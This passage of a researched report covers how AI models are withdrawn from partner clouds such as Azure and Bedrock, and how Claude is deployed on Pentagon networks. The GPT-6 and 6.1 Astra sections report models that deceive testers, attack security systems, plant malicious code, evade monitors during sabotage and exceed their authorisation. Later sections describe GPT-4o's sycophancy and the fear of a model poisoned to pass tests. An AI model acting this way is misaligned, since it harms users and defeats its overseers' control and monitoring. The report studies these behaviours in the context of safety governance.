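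The evidence that Astra stays within its instructions is mixed. OpenAI built a test that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not prove the model is reliable in other settings.

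*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes test results that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published on 28 September. In the institute's simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It created fake identities to deceive programmers and put malicious code into open-source projects. Astra often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had said were real.

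Monitoring matters more if the model's training is unreliable, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers instructed Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes do so without OpenAI's internal monitors detecting it.

### Whether the hosts had Astra during the pause

OpenAI has not said when Microsoft or Amazon received the weights. According to Axios, OpenAI trained Astra at its Stargate site in Texas, so neither host had an obvious need for a copy during training. OpenAI planned to work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations on outside testing, but did not name a cloud company.

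The launch dates limit how late Microsoft and Amazon could have received Astra's weights. Microsoft began offering the model to a limited group of Foundry customers on 3 September, the day OpenAI released it. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Foundry itself, so it must have had a working copy by then, and it presumably needed time to install and check it. It may well have received the weights in late August, while OpenAI was still holding back some training. It could have had them earlier, since its licence also covers models that OpenAI keeps for research. Amazon needed a copy by 8 September, when the model launched on Bedrock, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

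It is also unclear whether either host tested Astra for danger before selling it. In its launch post, Microsoft repeated OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model, meaning the one most likely to act as intended. Microsoft said OpenAI would publish the supporting tests but mentioned none of its own. Microsoft probably gave Astra its usual review for new flagship models, but it has not published the results.

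OpenAI could pause Astra on its own only while no host had a copy. If OpenAI had found a new problem on 2 September, it would probably have had to ask Microsoft not to launch. Microsoft would very likely have agreed, given how public the danger was, but its test of GPT-4 in India suggests that it has not always followed OpenAI's advice.

OpenAI also left itself almost no time as Astra's only host, since Foundry customers began getting access on the first day. This fits OpenAI's agreement to ship its products first on Azure, although OpenAI may simply have wanted the sales.

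### Safeguards on Azure and Bedrock

Some of Astra's safeguards reach the hosts automatically. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and that training is part of the weights, so Astra should be about as likely to refuse on Bedrock as on ChatGPT. The monitor that stops unauthorised actions is separate software, so someone has to run it alongside the model and pay for the extra computing power.

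OpenAI says it monitors all use of tools in "our external deployment of Astra". That phrase could cover Foundry and Bedrock, or only the services OpenAI runs itself. Amazon (2026) tells customers they can use Astra on Bedrock without agreeing to share their data with OpenAI. OpenAI's staff are therefore unlikely to watch that traffic, though AWS could run a copy of OpenAI's monitor inside its own network. In its launch announcement, AWS mentions the security of its own system but does not describe such a monitor.

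Microsoft lists content filters, access controls, safety evaluations and monitoring among Foundry's protections. Customers set up many of these themselves, unlike a monitor that OpenAI switches on for everyone, and Microsoft warns that the tools do not replace each customer's responsibility to choose suitable controls. A bank with a good security team might configure Foundry well enough to be safer than an ordinary ChatGPT user, but a careless or malicious customer would have little reason to do so.

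The hosts may have added equivalent protections without describing them publicly, but OpenAI has not published a comparison that would settle whether they have. OpenAI justified the release by citing a whole set of safeguards, including the monitor, so its argument that the risk is low enough does not fully apply on a host without the monitor.

### Models that were already on sale

There is no public sign that OpenAI withdrew a released model from any host after the Hugging Face break-in. When OpenAI described stopping its models immediately afterwards, it mentioned only its own research computers.

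Amazon was meanwhile expanding its service. On 17 August, the day before OpenAI published its account of the pause in training, AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) that customers could access GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Terra and Luna in more ways. Customers could also have Bedrock send their requests to whichever of several regions had capacity. Terra and Luna became available the same month in GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for US government work, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

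OpenAI had an argument for leaving these models alone, because it tested its safeguards retrospectively and concluded that the ones it used for customers at the time would have prevented the break-in. This is a decent reason to keep a model on ChatGPT, but a weaker reason to keep one on Bedrock, where AWS operates the service and may not use the same safeguards. OpenAI did not address the hosts separately.

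### GPT-6.1 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI went further on 28 September, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version planned for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. But *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It also went beyond what testers had asked it to do, without checking back for directions.

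News reports disagreed on whether OpenAI had delayed the model or scrapped it. Jackson's account suggests both were partly right, since OpenAI dropped this version but planned to build later ones from the same base model.

Two days later Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most capable model at the time, and also limited access to it. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Google offered Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts, to stop hackers from misusing it, and voluntarily gave the US government early access. Schenck's *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) adds that subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan would get access next. Google Cloud made the model generally available on 13 October, so the restriction lasted 13 days for its business customers.

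Google and OpenAI were worried about different dangers, which helps explain why they acted differently. Google feared that the wrong people would use Argon, and it could reduce that risk by choosing the users. OpenAI feared that GPT-6.1 Astra might deceive its users or go beyond what they had authorized. A limited release would have helped OpenAI less, because even careful customers would not necessarily have been safe.

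Google also risks less from a release that goes wrong. It both develops Argon and hosts it on Google Cloud, so it can withdraw the model there without asking another company. Once OpenAI had given GPT-6.1 Astra to Microsoft and Amazon, it could no longer have withdrawn the model from their clouds without asking them.

OpenAI's decision is fairly good evidence that it will give up a planned launch for safety reasons. It came a day before the company's annual conference for software developers, and Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But launching a model that had failed its safety tests would have been hard to defend that week. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without permission.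 OpenAI's president was also about to attend a White House event on AI.

Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right call but objects to a private company making it, because the next company might choose differently. OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to pause, and it could have released the model without permission too. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release, but OpenAI did not mention the committee in its August posts or in its 1 September post on Astra.

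OpenAI left the older GPT-6 Astra on sale throughout. On 29 September, a day after the AI Security Institute published its worrying results, OpenAI updated the model's system card with details of dots, its new always-on agents, which run on GPT-6 Astra. Withdrawing the model would have interrupted customers' work and required Microsoft and Amazon to act. *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's page in AWS's Bedrock documentation, gives 8 September 2027 as the earliest date its service there could end.

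## GPT-4o, retired in ChatGPT while Azure went on serving it

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's main model for over a year. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but Microsoft scheduled one version to stay on Azure until 1 October, and OpenAI planned to keep two versions in its own API until January 2027. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits blamed the model for serious harm to users, but OpenAI gave ordinary business reasons for retiring it and did not invoke its safety framework. The case therefore mostly shows how a model is normally retired from a partner cloud, and which contract terms would apply if a developer wanted to withdraw one faster.

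### The versions behind the name

OpenAI used the name GPT-4o for several models. Its API and Azure both offered versions dated May, August and November 2024. Once a version is generally available on Azure, Microsoft keeps its weights fixed, so customers' programs should behave the same from month to month. ChatGPT ran a separate version that OpenAI kept adjusting, with five major updates by May 2025 (Willison, 2025). OpenAI also sold this version to programmers under the name chatgpt-4o-latest.

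On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it endorsing harmful and delusional statements. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April.

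This was the closest OpenAI came to withdrawing GPT-4o over its behavior. It was easy to do because OpenAI ran ChatGPT itself, had the earlier version ready, and still left users with a model of the same name. Azure's customers were using the dated versions, so Microsoft presumably had nothing to remove.

OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour "can raise safety concerns", including for users' mental health. But its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, treated the problem mainly as a mistake in adjusting the model's personality. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would not have required a withdrawal, because it tracked biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI's ability to improve itself, and encouraging a user's delusions doesn't fit any of those categories.

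### Removed, restored and retired

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers. Some people had become attached to it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI said it did so because some subscribers needed more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

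In the same month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, some over deaths and others over delusions or breakdowns that the plaintiffs blamed on the model. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death.

OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement on 29 January, about two weeks ahead. It gave two reasons: its newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that users had missed, and only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not mention the lawsuits or a dangerous capability, and it made no immediate change to the API. If OpenAI had concluded that GPT-4o was too dangerous to serve, it would have had no good reason to leave it available to thousands of businesses and to Microsoft.

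OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest from its API on 17 February, four days after the ChatGPT retirement, so the version that critics had complained about most disappeared from both of OpenAI's services at almost the same time. OpenAI may have welcomed its removal while the lawsuits were under way. But it had given programmers notice in November, and VentureBeat offered the simpler explanation that GPT-5.1 could do more for a similar or lower price.

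| Service | Version of GPT-4o | Scheduled end |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Chat version | 13 February 2026 |
| Custom GPTs for business, enterprise and education customers | GPT-4o as offered in ChatGPT | 3 April 2026 |
| OpenAI's API | chatgpt-4o-latest | 17 February 2026 |
| OpenAI's API | May 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
| OpenAI's API | August and November 2024 | 14 January 2027 |
| Azure, standard deployments | May and August 2024 | 31 March 2026 |
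| Azure | November 2024 | 1 October 2026 |
| Azure, customers' fine-tuned versions | August 2024 | 1 October 2027 |

OpenAI gave organisations an extra seven weeks to replace GPT-4o in their custom GPTs, which are assistants that customers build inside ChatGPT. The API dates come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and a later edition of the same schedule.

Microsoft and OpenAI each ended GPT-4o on their own timetable. On 31 March Microsoft moved standard Azure deployments of the two older versions to GPT-5.1, which it had added in eight regions to make the move possible. Its June schedule still listed both versions with an end date of 1 October, probably for customers on other kinds of deployment. The November 2024 version had the same end date, three and a half months before OpenAI planned to remove it from its own API.

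Microsoft lets customers keep using their own fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o for longer, until October 2027, whereas OpenAI ends fine-tuned versions when it retires the base model. A Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila (2026) told customers in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that from April Microsoft would be the only company offering to fine-tune the model. The employee also promised that fine-tuned versions would run until 31 March 2027, and by June Microsoft had extended that date by six months.

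Microsoft therefore plans to spend more than eight months serving fine-tuned versions of a model that OpenAI no longer sells through its standard API. To do that, it must keep GPT-4o's weights, or something very close to them. This is harmless if the model is merely old, and OpenAI has presumably agreed to it. If OpenAI were withdrawing a model for safety reasons, it would have to ask the host to remove the fine-tuned versions too, because the host could remove the original from its catalogue and leave hundreds of customers' versions running.

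### Notice periods

Microsoft normally retires an OpenAI model 18 months after launch. It stops accepting new customers for the model after 12 months and emails existing ones at least 60 days before retirement. It retires some other developers' models sooner. Customers can't get an extension, although Microsoft has changed retirement dates itself, including those for the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o.

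Amazon has two sets of rules for retiring models on Bedrock, depending on when the model launched there. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, a model that launched before 7 September 2026 stays on Bedrock for at least 12 months. It has "Legacy" status for at least the last six months, which means that AWS has announced its retirement and closed it to new customers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is one of these models, and its end date will be no earlier than 13 July 2027, according to AWS's *GPT-5.6 Sol*. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle*, most newer models get six months' notice and the rest get 45 days. If Anthropic and AWS publish different end dates for a Claude model, only the AWS date applies on Bedrock.

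In its general terms, Google Cloud has long promised 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service, unless it offers a materially similar replacement. A customer could argue that Claude Fable 5 is itself a service, but Google could reply that the service is its AI platform, or that the next Claude model is similar enough. So the retirement date Google publishes for each Claude model is probably a better guide for customers than the general promise.

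The companies don't always keep to these minimums. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. On 14 October 2026, it gave three months' notice that the last two versions of GPT-4o would leave the API on 14 January, and its schedule lists no such reason. On 10 October, AWS gave several older Claude models Legacy status in Mumbai and Singapore and set their end for 13 November, less than five weeks later, though it may have warned those customers earlier by other means. Still, both cases suggest that a published notice period is a weak guarantee even without safety concerns, so it would be unlikely to delay an urgent withdrawal for long.

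### Reserved capacity and extended access

Azure, Bedrock and Google Cloud all let customers reserve capacity. When a model is retired on Azure, Microsoft automatically moves most standard customers to a replacement, but customers with reserved capacity must move themselves. If they don't, their requests return an error. Private DevOps, a consultancy, points out that this causes problems for the customers who planned most carefully. A bank that reserved capacity, or told Azure never to upgrade its model without permission, will find that its program stops working on the retirement date if it hasn't switched models, while a less careful customer will probably get the new model automatically.

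Azure customers at least keep their reserved capacity. Microsoft describes it as "model-agnostic and fungible", so a customer can use what remains of a reservation on another model. Microsoft can also switch a deployment to the new model in 20 to 30 minutes without interrupting service, if the old model is still running when the switch begins.

AWS does not promise this flexibility in its lifecycle rules. A customer can't make a new reservation once a model has Legacy status. Existing reservations continue, but requests fail after the end date and AWS does not move anyone to a newer model. Google sells reserved capacity as a fixed-term subscription, so its customers run a similar risk.

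Customers usually have to pay for extended access. For the older group of Bedrock models, the developer can raise the price during the last three months or more before the end date. OpenAI tells API customers that they may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, similar to the private arrangements that Bedrock allows. A developer that withdrew a model because it considered it dangerous could decline to sell such an arrangement.

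### Clauses that allow a faster removal

Each host allows itself an exception to its normal notice period. Microsoft reserves the right to "an emergency retirement with shortened notice" if a model has compliance or security issues. A model that is very good at hacking would easily qualify. A model that helps a novice grow a dangerous virus would qualify only if "security" includes public safety, and the case for including the flattering version of GPT-4o would have been weaker still. Microsoft's lifecycle policy does not specify who decides, or whether OpenAI's opinion would be enough.

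AWS can give less than its usual 12 months' notice in an emergency or to address a "risk of harm to the Services or AWS", but it must still give customers as much notice as is reasonably practicable. The quoted phrase covers only harm to Amazon and its systems, so a danger to the public would justify shorter notice only if it counted as an emergency, a term the agreement does not define.

Anthropic's own terms have a similar gap. AWS publishes them because Anthropic, not Amazon, is the legal seller of Claude on Bedrock. Anthropic may suspend a customer's access if it reasonably believes there is a "risk to or attack on" its services, if the customer breaks its rules, if the law forbids it to provide the service, or if serving the customer would become materially more expensive. The terms don't list the model itself turning out to be dangerous to other people as a ground for suspension, though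 Anthropic could probably make a decent case that a serious jailbreak is a risk to its services. Otherwise, it can end the contract for any reason, but only with 30 days' notice.

These gaps probably reflect who negotiated the documents. Lawyers wrote them to protect a seller from hackers, unpaid bills and lawsuits. The people a dangerous model might hurt were not customers, so they had no part in the negotiations.

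Google's general terms leave it free to make changes in order to comply with the law or address a material security risk. That wording is broad enough to cover most hacking cases but, like Microsoft's, covers biological weapons less clearly.

OpenAI's exception is the broadest, since it covers any "safety or compliance concerns" that require a faster timeline. It now also applies to one model on Amazon Bedrock, GPT-6.1 Sol. AWS's rules for newer models treat it as a special case that follows OpenAI's own retirement terms and has no separate minimum date on Bedrock. If OpenAI retired the model early because it was dangerous, a Bedrock customer could not complain that AWS had promised another six months.

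This is the clearest public sign that a host will let a developer's safety decision determine how long a model stays on its service. But the clause deals with what customers can expect, and doesn't commit AWS to remove the model within an hour, or at all, when OpenAI asks. AWS also names only this model, not the more dangerous GPT-6 Astra.

### A year of reserved capacity and a request to remove the model today

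Suppose a bank pays $1.2 million on 1 September for a year of reserved capacity on one of OpenAI's models in Azure. On 1 December OpenAI discovers that the model gives criminals real help in attacking hospital computers, and asks Microsoft to remove it the same day. The bank still has $900,000 of unused capacity.

Microsoft's public terms allow it to agree. It can call the danger a security issue, declare an emergency retirement and cut the notice from 60 days to a few hours. The bank's program then starts returning errors, since Microsoft does not move reserved deployments automatically. The bank can use its remaining capacity for another model, but it may need to test the replacement for weeks before trusting it with customers' accounts. The new model may also need more capacity to do the same job.

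Microsoft doesn't promise a refund in its lifecycle policy. If the bank can use the capacity elsewhere, Microsoft can argue that it has delivered what it sold. The bank would have a better claim if no suitable replacement existed. The result would depend on the bank's subscription agreement, which a large bank has probably negotiated for itself. Microsoft might offer a credit anyway to keep a good customer.

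If the bank had instead negotiated the same reservation for a Claude model on Bedrock, and Anthropic made the request, AWS could treat the danger as an emergency. If Anthropic had a right to revoke AWS's licence for the model, AWS could more simply rely on a separate exception for lost licence rights. AWS can also end a customer's whole agreement immediately if its relationship with a technology supplier ends or forces it to change how it provides the technology. AWS would be very unlikely to close a bank's account over one model, but the clause gives it broad protection against losing a supplier.

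The bank would struggle to recover its wider losses, such as $5 million in lost profit if the removal delayed a new product. The AWS agreement excludes liability for lost profits and, apart from service credits, for unavailable services. It limits most other claims to what the customer paid for the affected service in the previous 12 months, here $1.2 million. Anthropic's terms have a similar limit and exclude all liability for suspensions they allow.

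The claim for the unused $900,000 is different because the bank would be asking for a refund on capacity it never received, not compensation for lost business. AWS and Anthropic might reply that their terms exclude this too, and the order form for the reservation could settle the point either way. If the bank won, one of them would owe it up to $900,000, which either company could easily afford. A withdrawal that affected a thousand such customers would cost much more, though still mostly in refunds.

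Customers' contracts therefore look like a fairly small obstacle to a withdrawal, since they let the host withdraw a model and leave the customer with most of the loss. But they don't require the host to act. If Microsoft or AWS looked at the evidence and decided there was no emergency, its public terms would let it keep serving the model, and it could use the ordinary notice period to justify waiting.

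The contract between the developer and the host would then matter most. It could require the host to remove a model on request, set a deadline in hours and say which company judges the danger. It could also make the developer pay the refunds, which would make the host more willing to help and the developer more reluctant to ask. Or the host might have insisted on a minimum period of availability, since it has sold year-long reservations that rely on one. When Amazon removed Fable 5 in June, the government's order made these questions less important.

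If AWS refused, Anthropic would still have one option of its own. It has a direct contract with every Claude customer on Bedrock, so it could give them all 30 days' notice that their right to use Claude was ending. The bank would then have no permission to use the model, but AWS's servers would keep answering the bank's requests until AWS changed a setting.

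## Claude on classified government clouds, and whether Anthropic could switch it off

Anthropic has even less control over Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks than on Bedrock. It has told two courts that once a model is running on those networks, the company cannot change it, shut it down or see how people use it. The US government at first argued the opposite but later dropped the argument.

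The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive defence systems, and Anthropic sued in California and Washington.

The government said it feared, among other things, that Anthropic would interfere with Claude during a military operation. Both sides therefore had to say what a developer can still do to a model inside an isolated cloud, a subject companies rarely discuss in public.

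### Anthropic's control after delivery

Amodei (2026) writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work, through Anthropic's partners' platforms.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, gave most of the technical evidence in a written declaration. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". He added that Anthropic staff cannot log into a Pentagon system to modify or disable a model during an operation.

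Judge Rita Lin set out more of his evidence in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to that evidence, Anthropic's part in a deployment ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. The model cannot change or degrade by itself after that, and Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts.

Some of Claude's usual protections are missing or weaker in Claude Gov. Its monitor gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy is only a contract, which Anthropic has no technical way to enforce.

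| Form of control | Anthropic's own service | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training before release | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Blocking a dangerous exchange | Anthropic's safeguards can step in | The monitor cannot step in |
| Seeing how people use the model | Anthropic, unless it has agreed to keep no data | Not Anthropic |
| Installing a new version | Anthropic | The Pentagon, after its own tests and the host's |
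| Shutting the model down | Anthropic | Presumably the host or the Pentagon |

If someone on a classified network found a way to make Claude do something dangerous, Anthropic would learn of it only if the Pentagon or the host reported it. Anthropic could still discover a fault by testing its own copy or seeing a similar model misbehave elsewhere, but it couldn't check whether the fault had already caused harm on the Pentagon's systems.

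Anthropic had a reason to play down its control, since it was trying to persuade judges that it posed no threat. But the Pentagon and its contractors know how their own systems work and could easily have contradicted false claims. The government produced no evidence that Anthropic could reach a deployed model, and Lin treated the point as conceded. The evidence is therefore fairly strong for the Pentagon's systems. It may not hold for every other agency, and Lin decided the case on written evidence, without a trial.

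### Approving an update, or a stop

Anthropic cannot disable Claude remotely through an update, because others must approve every new version. It also cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement to change the model's behaviour.

The cloud providers and the Pentagon then run security tests and evaluate the new model. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic answers their questions but neither runs nor supervises the tests. The old version keeps running until the Pentagon decides to deploy the new one.

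These checks make sense for a military customer, which doesn't want a supplier to change a tool without warning, but they also delay safety fixes. Even if Anthropic trained a safer version in a week, the dangerous one would stay in use while the host and the Pentagon tested its replacement. The published evidence doesn't show a faster route for emergencies, though a private agreement might provide one.

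A complete stop wouldn't need a new model. Someone with access to the closed network could make the servers reject requests, as Amazon did on Bedrock in June. But the host's staff would be cutting off a military customer, so they would probably want the Pentagon's agreement before acting on a call from Anthropic. If the Pentagon's own staff or a contractor controlled the software, Anthropic would have to persuade them too. Defence contractors also build Claude into products they supply to the government, and each product might need a separate change.

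The Pentagon's attempt to remove Claude gives a rough idea of how long a full withdrawal could take. In early March, its chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks, even though the Pentagon had just called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. The order also covered contractors' work for the Pentagon. The deadline was an upper limit, and staff could presumably have blocked a single model much sooner.

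Civilian agencies moved faster. On 27 February, the day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the Office of Personnel Management announced that it had blocked Claude. The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. These agencies probably relied on Claude less, or used it in ways that were easier to replace.

An earlier problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also shows how much a fix can depend on other companies. In 2025 the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic had to work with outside partners and the government to fix this. Everyone wanted the CDC to have more access, so they had little reason to disagree. A request to withdraw Claude would probably meet more resistance.

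### The government's fear of interference

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, made the government's case in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. The Pentagon would then depend on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The memo did not explain how Anthropic would get into the system.

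Michael repeated the warning in a declaration on 17 March, saying he thought it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped the shutdown claim and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, or hide a harmful behaviour in it before delivery. They told the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's true concern.

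The second argument is technically more plausible. Anthropic trains the model, and testers cannot examine every situation in which it might behave badly. A developer that wanted to sabotage its customer could try to train a model that behaved well in tests and failed later, but so could any other AI supplier. The Pentagon had begun auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious changes, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any.

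Michael also complained that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later said he was referring to a December 2025 meeting where Anthropic's leaders reportedly said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. If his account is right, Anthropic was asking for a contractual say over some uses of Claude. The Pentagon could have broken such an agreement, and Anthropic's software would not have stopped it.

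### The California ruling

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the law behind one of the two designations. That law targets an adversary who might sabotage a system, and Lin read it as covering secret acts, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms.

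Anthropic's lack of control helped its case. Lin found that the Pentagon had based its risk assessment on a misunderstanding of the technology that Anthropic could easily have corrected if asked. The Pentagon already tests each model and chooses when to install it, so she did not consider the risk of poisoned updates an emergency that justified acting without notice.

Lin did not decide whether a developer should be able to withdraw a model from a military network. If Anthropic had kept a remote switch for safety reasons, the government would have had a stronger argument that interference was possible. But the government would still have needed some reason to think Anthropic would use the switch for sabotage, and Lin found none. Her ruling also left the Pentagon free to use the normal process to stop buying Claude.

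### The appeals ruling

The other designation rested on a different statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to such designations go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld this one by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. They accepted that keeping Claude in the information systems of the Pentagon or its contractors posed a national security risk covered by the statute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they regarded balancing the risks of new technology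 as part of the defence secretary's job.

The majority saw the risk in the continued use of Claude, so its finding doesn't seem to depend on whether Anthropic has a remote switch. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the appeals court in April that it had no kill switch after deployment. At the hearing in May, Katsas seemed ready to set that question aside. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him as saying that, even without a real-time kill switch, the government would worry that "the model is unpredictable".

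The two courts therefore probably disagree less about the technology than their rulings suggest. Lin looked for a good reason to expect sabotage and found none. The appeals majority deferred more to the Pentagon's judgment about a supplier whose product it could not fully inspect.

Anthropic's control over Claude comes from training, and by the summer the government's lawyers were presenting that influence as the danger. Withdrawing a model that is already running would require a different kind of control, which Anthropic says it does not have on the government's classified networks.

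Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. The Clearinghouse writes that she thought it did, but almost certainly meant "did not", since thinking it did would have supported the majority.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words point to different threats. The court had not decided on the request by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court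 will probably grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### A power that the customer sees as a defect

One of Anthropic's best arguments in court was that it could not withdraw Claude from the Pentagon's systems by itself, but that argument fits badly with its safety promises. Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic promised in its safety framework to withdraw a model if no safeguard could make it acceptable. By then, Claude Gov had been running on the Pentagon's systems for almost a year. If the promise covered those systems, Anthropic could have kept it only by persuading other people to act.

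The Pentagon has good reasons to want a Claude that Anthropic cannot switch off. An analyst who relies on Claude during a war cannot lose access because Anthropic has changed its mind. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Joel Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government in the appeal. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, made a similar point at the May hearing when she warned that Anthropic might add new red lines.

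This objection is stronger against a veto over military operations than against a safety withdrawal. If Anthropic discovered that a version of Claude sometimes hides serious errors in its reports, the Pentagon would want to know and might switch the model off itself, because its own people would suffer from the errors. The two sides are more likely to disagree if the danger falls mainly on others, or if the Pentagon thinks a faulty model is better than none during a battle.

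It may also be hard to tell whether a developer is withdrawing a model for safety reasons or trying to veto a customer's decisions. Anthropic made a safety judgment when it said it opposed lethal autonomous warfare partly because Claude was not reliable enough for it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth treated that position as an attempt to seize a veto over the military. A developer that withdrew a model for a technical reason could face the same suspicion, particularly if it had recently argued with the customer.

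The government might also try to prevent a withdrawal. When Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders in February, he threatened to make them supply Claude without their restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Three days later he ordered the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while the department found a replacement. Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic didn't help during that period. Nobody has tested in court whether the government could force a developer to keep supplying a model that the developer believes is dangerous.

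Other suppliers may decide that it is safer not to ask for a power to withdraw. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in the case, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. The designation arose from limits on use and a breakdown of trust, so a narrow clause about safety emergencies might not provoke the same response, but a company that wants defence contracts now has a reason not to risk asking for one.

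For some dangers, the lack of an off switch matters less on a classified network than on a public cloud. The users have security clearances, so an amateur trying to make a virus is unlikely to be among them. The bigger worries are that the model might behave badly or that the government might misuse it. A stop that needs the government's consent would be little use against government misuse.

The conflict would be smaller if the Pentagon kept a tested replacement ready, because a customer that can switch models within a day has less to fear from a withdrawal. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong one. That move would have been orderly and made with the Pentagon's agreement, and the published evidence contains no plan for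 a faster exit.

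## Laws under which a government can order a model withdrawn

Existing law lets the European Commission tell a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market. The US Commerce Department has used export controls to much the same effect, though its legal authority to do so is weaker. The White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies is voluntary, and bills that would give the US government a power designed for this purpose are still proposals.

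Both existing powers apply most clearly to developers, so a developer ordered to withdraw a model may still need its hosts to cooperate, though it can at least give them a legal reason to do so.

### The European Commission's power

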